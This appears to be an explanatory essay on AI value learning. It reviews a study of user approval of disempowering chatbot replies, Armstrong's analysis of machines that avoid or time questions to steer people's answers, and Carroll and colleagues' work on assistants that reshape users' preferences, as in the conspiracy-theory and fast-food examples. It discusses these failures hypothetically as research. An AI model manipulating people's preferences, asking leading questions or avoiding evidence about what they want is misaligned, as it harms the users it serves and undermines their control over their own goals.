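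Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average where people had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average where they had acted against their values or accepted judgments that weren't their own. The researchers attributed the low approval to the regret that often appeared in those conversations.

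So people marked Claude down when they could see that something had gone wrong, but not when they still believed what it had told them. We would expect this if ratings measure how well a system serves the goal a person has in mind at the time. For example, someone might ask for a message to send to an ex-partner and realize only after sending it that they wanted to be understood.

The study has several weaknesses. The first two authors work at Anthropic, and the company's models rated the conversations for severity. The larger model was within one severity level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but there are only four levels, so two random choices would be that close about 63 per cent of the time. Users who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Some may have been glad to hand over a decision, which needn't go against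 their values. The potential for disempowerment also became more common in the user-rated sample over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether this came from changes in the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people rated.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering ones were. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so its scores didn't reproduce the users' apparent bias, but they didn't correct it either.

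All this evidence predates Anthropic's publication of the constitution in January 2026, so it doesn't test the published version. There is also little evidence so far that chatbots' personal help benefits people in the long run. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025 on the psychological effects of sustained AI use, and neither found a clear lasting improvement in wellbeing.

### A reason not to ask

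Asking people more questions may not solve the problem, because a machine that will act on the answers may have a reason to avoid a question or influence the reply. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how this can happen with an example borrowed from a comedy sketch. A machine assigns equal probability to cakes being good and to deaths being good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. Each cake or death scores 1 if it is the right thing to produce and 0 if it isn't.

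If the machine doesn't ask, it causes the deaths, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than the 0.5 it expects from a cake. The value of asking depends on how it scores what it will do afterwards:

- By its present, undecided values: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1
- By the values it will have learned: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) = 2

With the first method, the machine doesn't ask, because it judges future actions using its current uncertainty, even though it will take those actions only once that uncertainty is gone. The second method corrects this error.

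Now suppose the machine can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake and scores 1. Not asking still scores 1.5, because the machine stays undecided until someone tells it the answer. So it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would ask.

Armstrong proposes a rule called "conservation of expected ethics". The probability the machine assigns to each possible value now must equal the probability it expects, on average, to assign later, whatever it does in the meantime. A machine that can predict the answer "cake" must already treat that answer as correct, so it gains nothing by staying silent. The rule also has to hold given any other fact, such as which option is easier to produce. Otherwise the machine could still gain by avoiding evidence that the right option is the harder one. Armstrong wasn't sure how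 to build a machine that obeys this rule, or whether the rule is too strict to be useful.

The same motive could arise in a less absurd case. If Ines's assistant can arrange three good trips abroad for the effort of one good stay on the farm, it may score higher if she turns out to prefer travel. It could therefore ask her on a wet evening after a quarrel with her cousins, when she is more likely to choose travel. Armstrong mentions similar tactics, such as asking leading questions or choosing a moment when someone is tired.

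His rule works best if there is a right answer for the machine to predict. A machine that could decide whether to ask Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers for choices or prices could often control which bet they ranked higher. To follow the rule, it could not treat either answer as straightforward evidence of what they wanted.

Armstrong's alternative is a machine that is indifferent to changes in its goals. When people tell it to switch goals, it receives a fixed adjustment that cancels any expected gain or loss. If it expected to score 10 with its old goal and expects 4 with the new one, it gets 6 extra points for switching. It has no reason to resist the change or to bring it about. But it also has no reason to find out what people want, and it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now.

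### Which Bob should judge?

A system can also change the person it is helping. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman with health problems who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

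Their simplest example has numbers. Each day, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now gives 10 points to a day without them and −100 to a day with them. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who gives −100 to a day without them and 100 to a day with them. If the system then leaves him alone for a day, he goes back to his old self. Over three days, the totals depend on whose scores the system uses:

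| Who judges | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob as he is at the start of each day | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |

The last row favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, though it may look like a fair compromise. He objects on the first day but approves by the second. Over two days, leaving him alone would still score higher, 20 to 0, so a system that plans further ahead has more reason to change him.

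The system should not always trust the earlier self. Carroll and colleagues show why with an example that has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once it has, she is glad and wants it to continue. Many people would side with the later Diana and the earlier Bob. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, no rule based only on them can give both answers.

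The researchers compare eight rules for choosing whose scores count, and each has serious drawbacks. Using the initial scores can lock people into preferences they would have outgrown. It can even make them miserable. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, for example, but he would hate the life once he had it. Ignoring the future removes the incentive for slow manipulation, but a system that looks only one step ahead may still offer clickbait, which pleases people at first and then destroys their trust. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would find the result at least as good as being left alone, which for Bob and Diana means doing nothing.

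This is a problem for narrow value learning too, since a system can change people while helping them with one small task at a time. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which version of a person should count. But a friend usually changes someone slowly and can be changed in return, whereas a company can run the same system on millions of people and adjust it to do whatever keeps them satisfied.

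Knowing people's terminal values would settle some of these cases. If Bob wants to know the truth both before and after he sees the videos, he wants the videos because he wrongly thinks they tell him the truth. His high scores rest on a mistake about means, so nobody has to choose between his earlier and later selves. Diana may want to be fit the whole time but misjudge, while she is on the couch, how she will feel after a run. Carroll and colleagues' model combines beliefs, moods and preferences in a single "cognitive state" because current methods cannot reliably separate them. A system that can't tell a new belief from a new end will overestimate how often a person's selves conflict. But the woman who asked for fast food may have learned nothing false about her health. She may now care less about a long life and more about enjoying her dinner. If so, her assistant could know both sets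 of ends perfectly and still have to decide which to serve.
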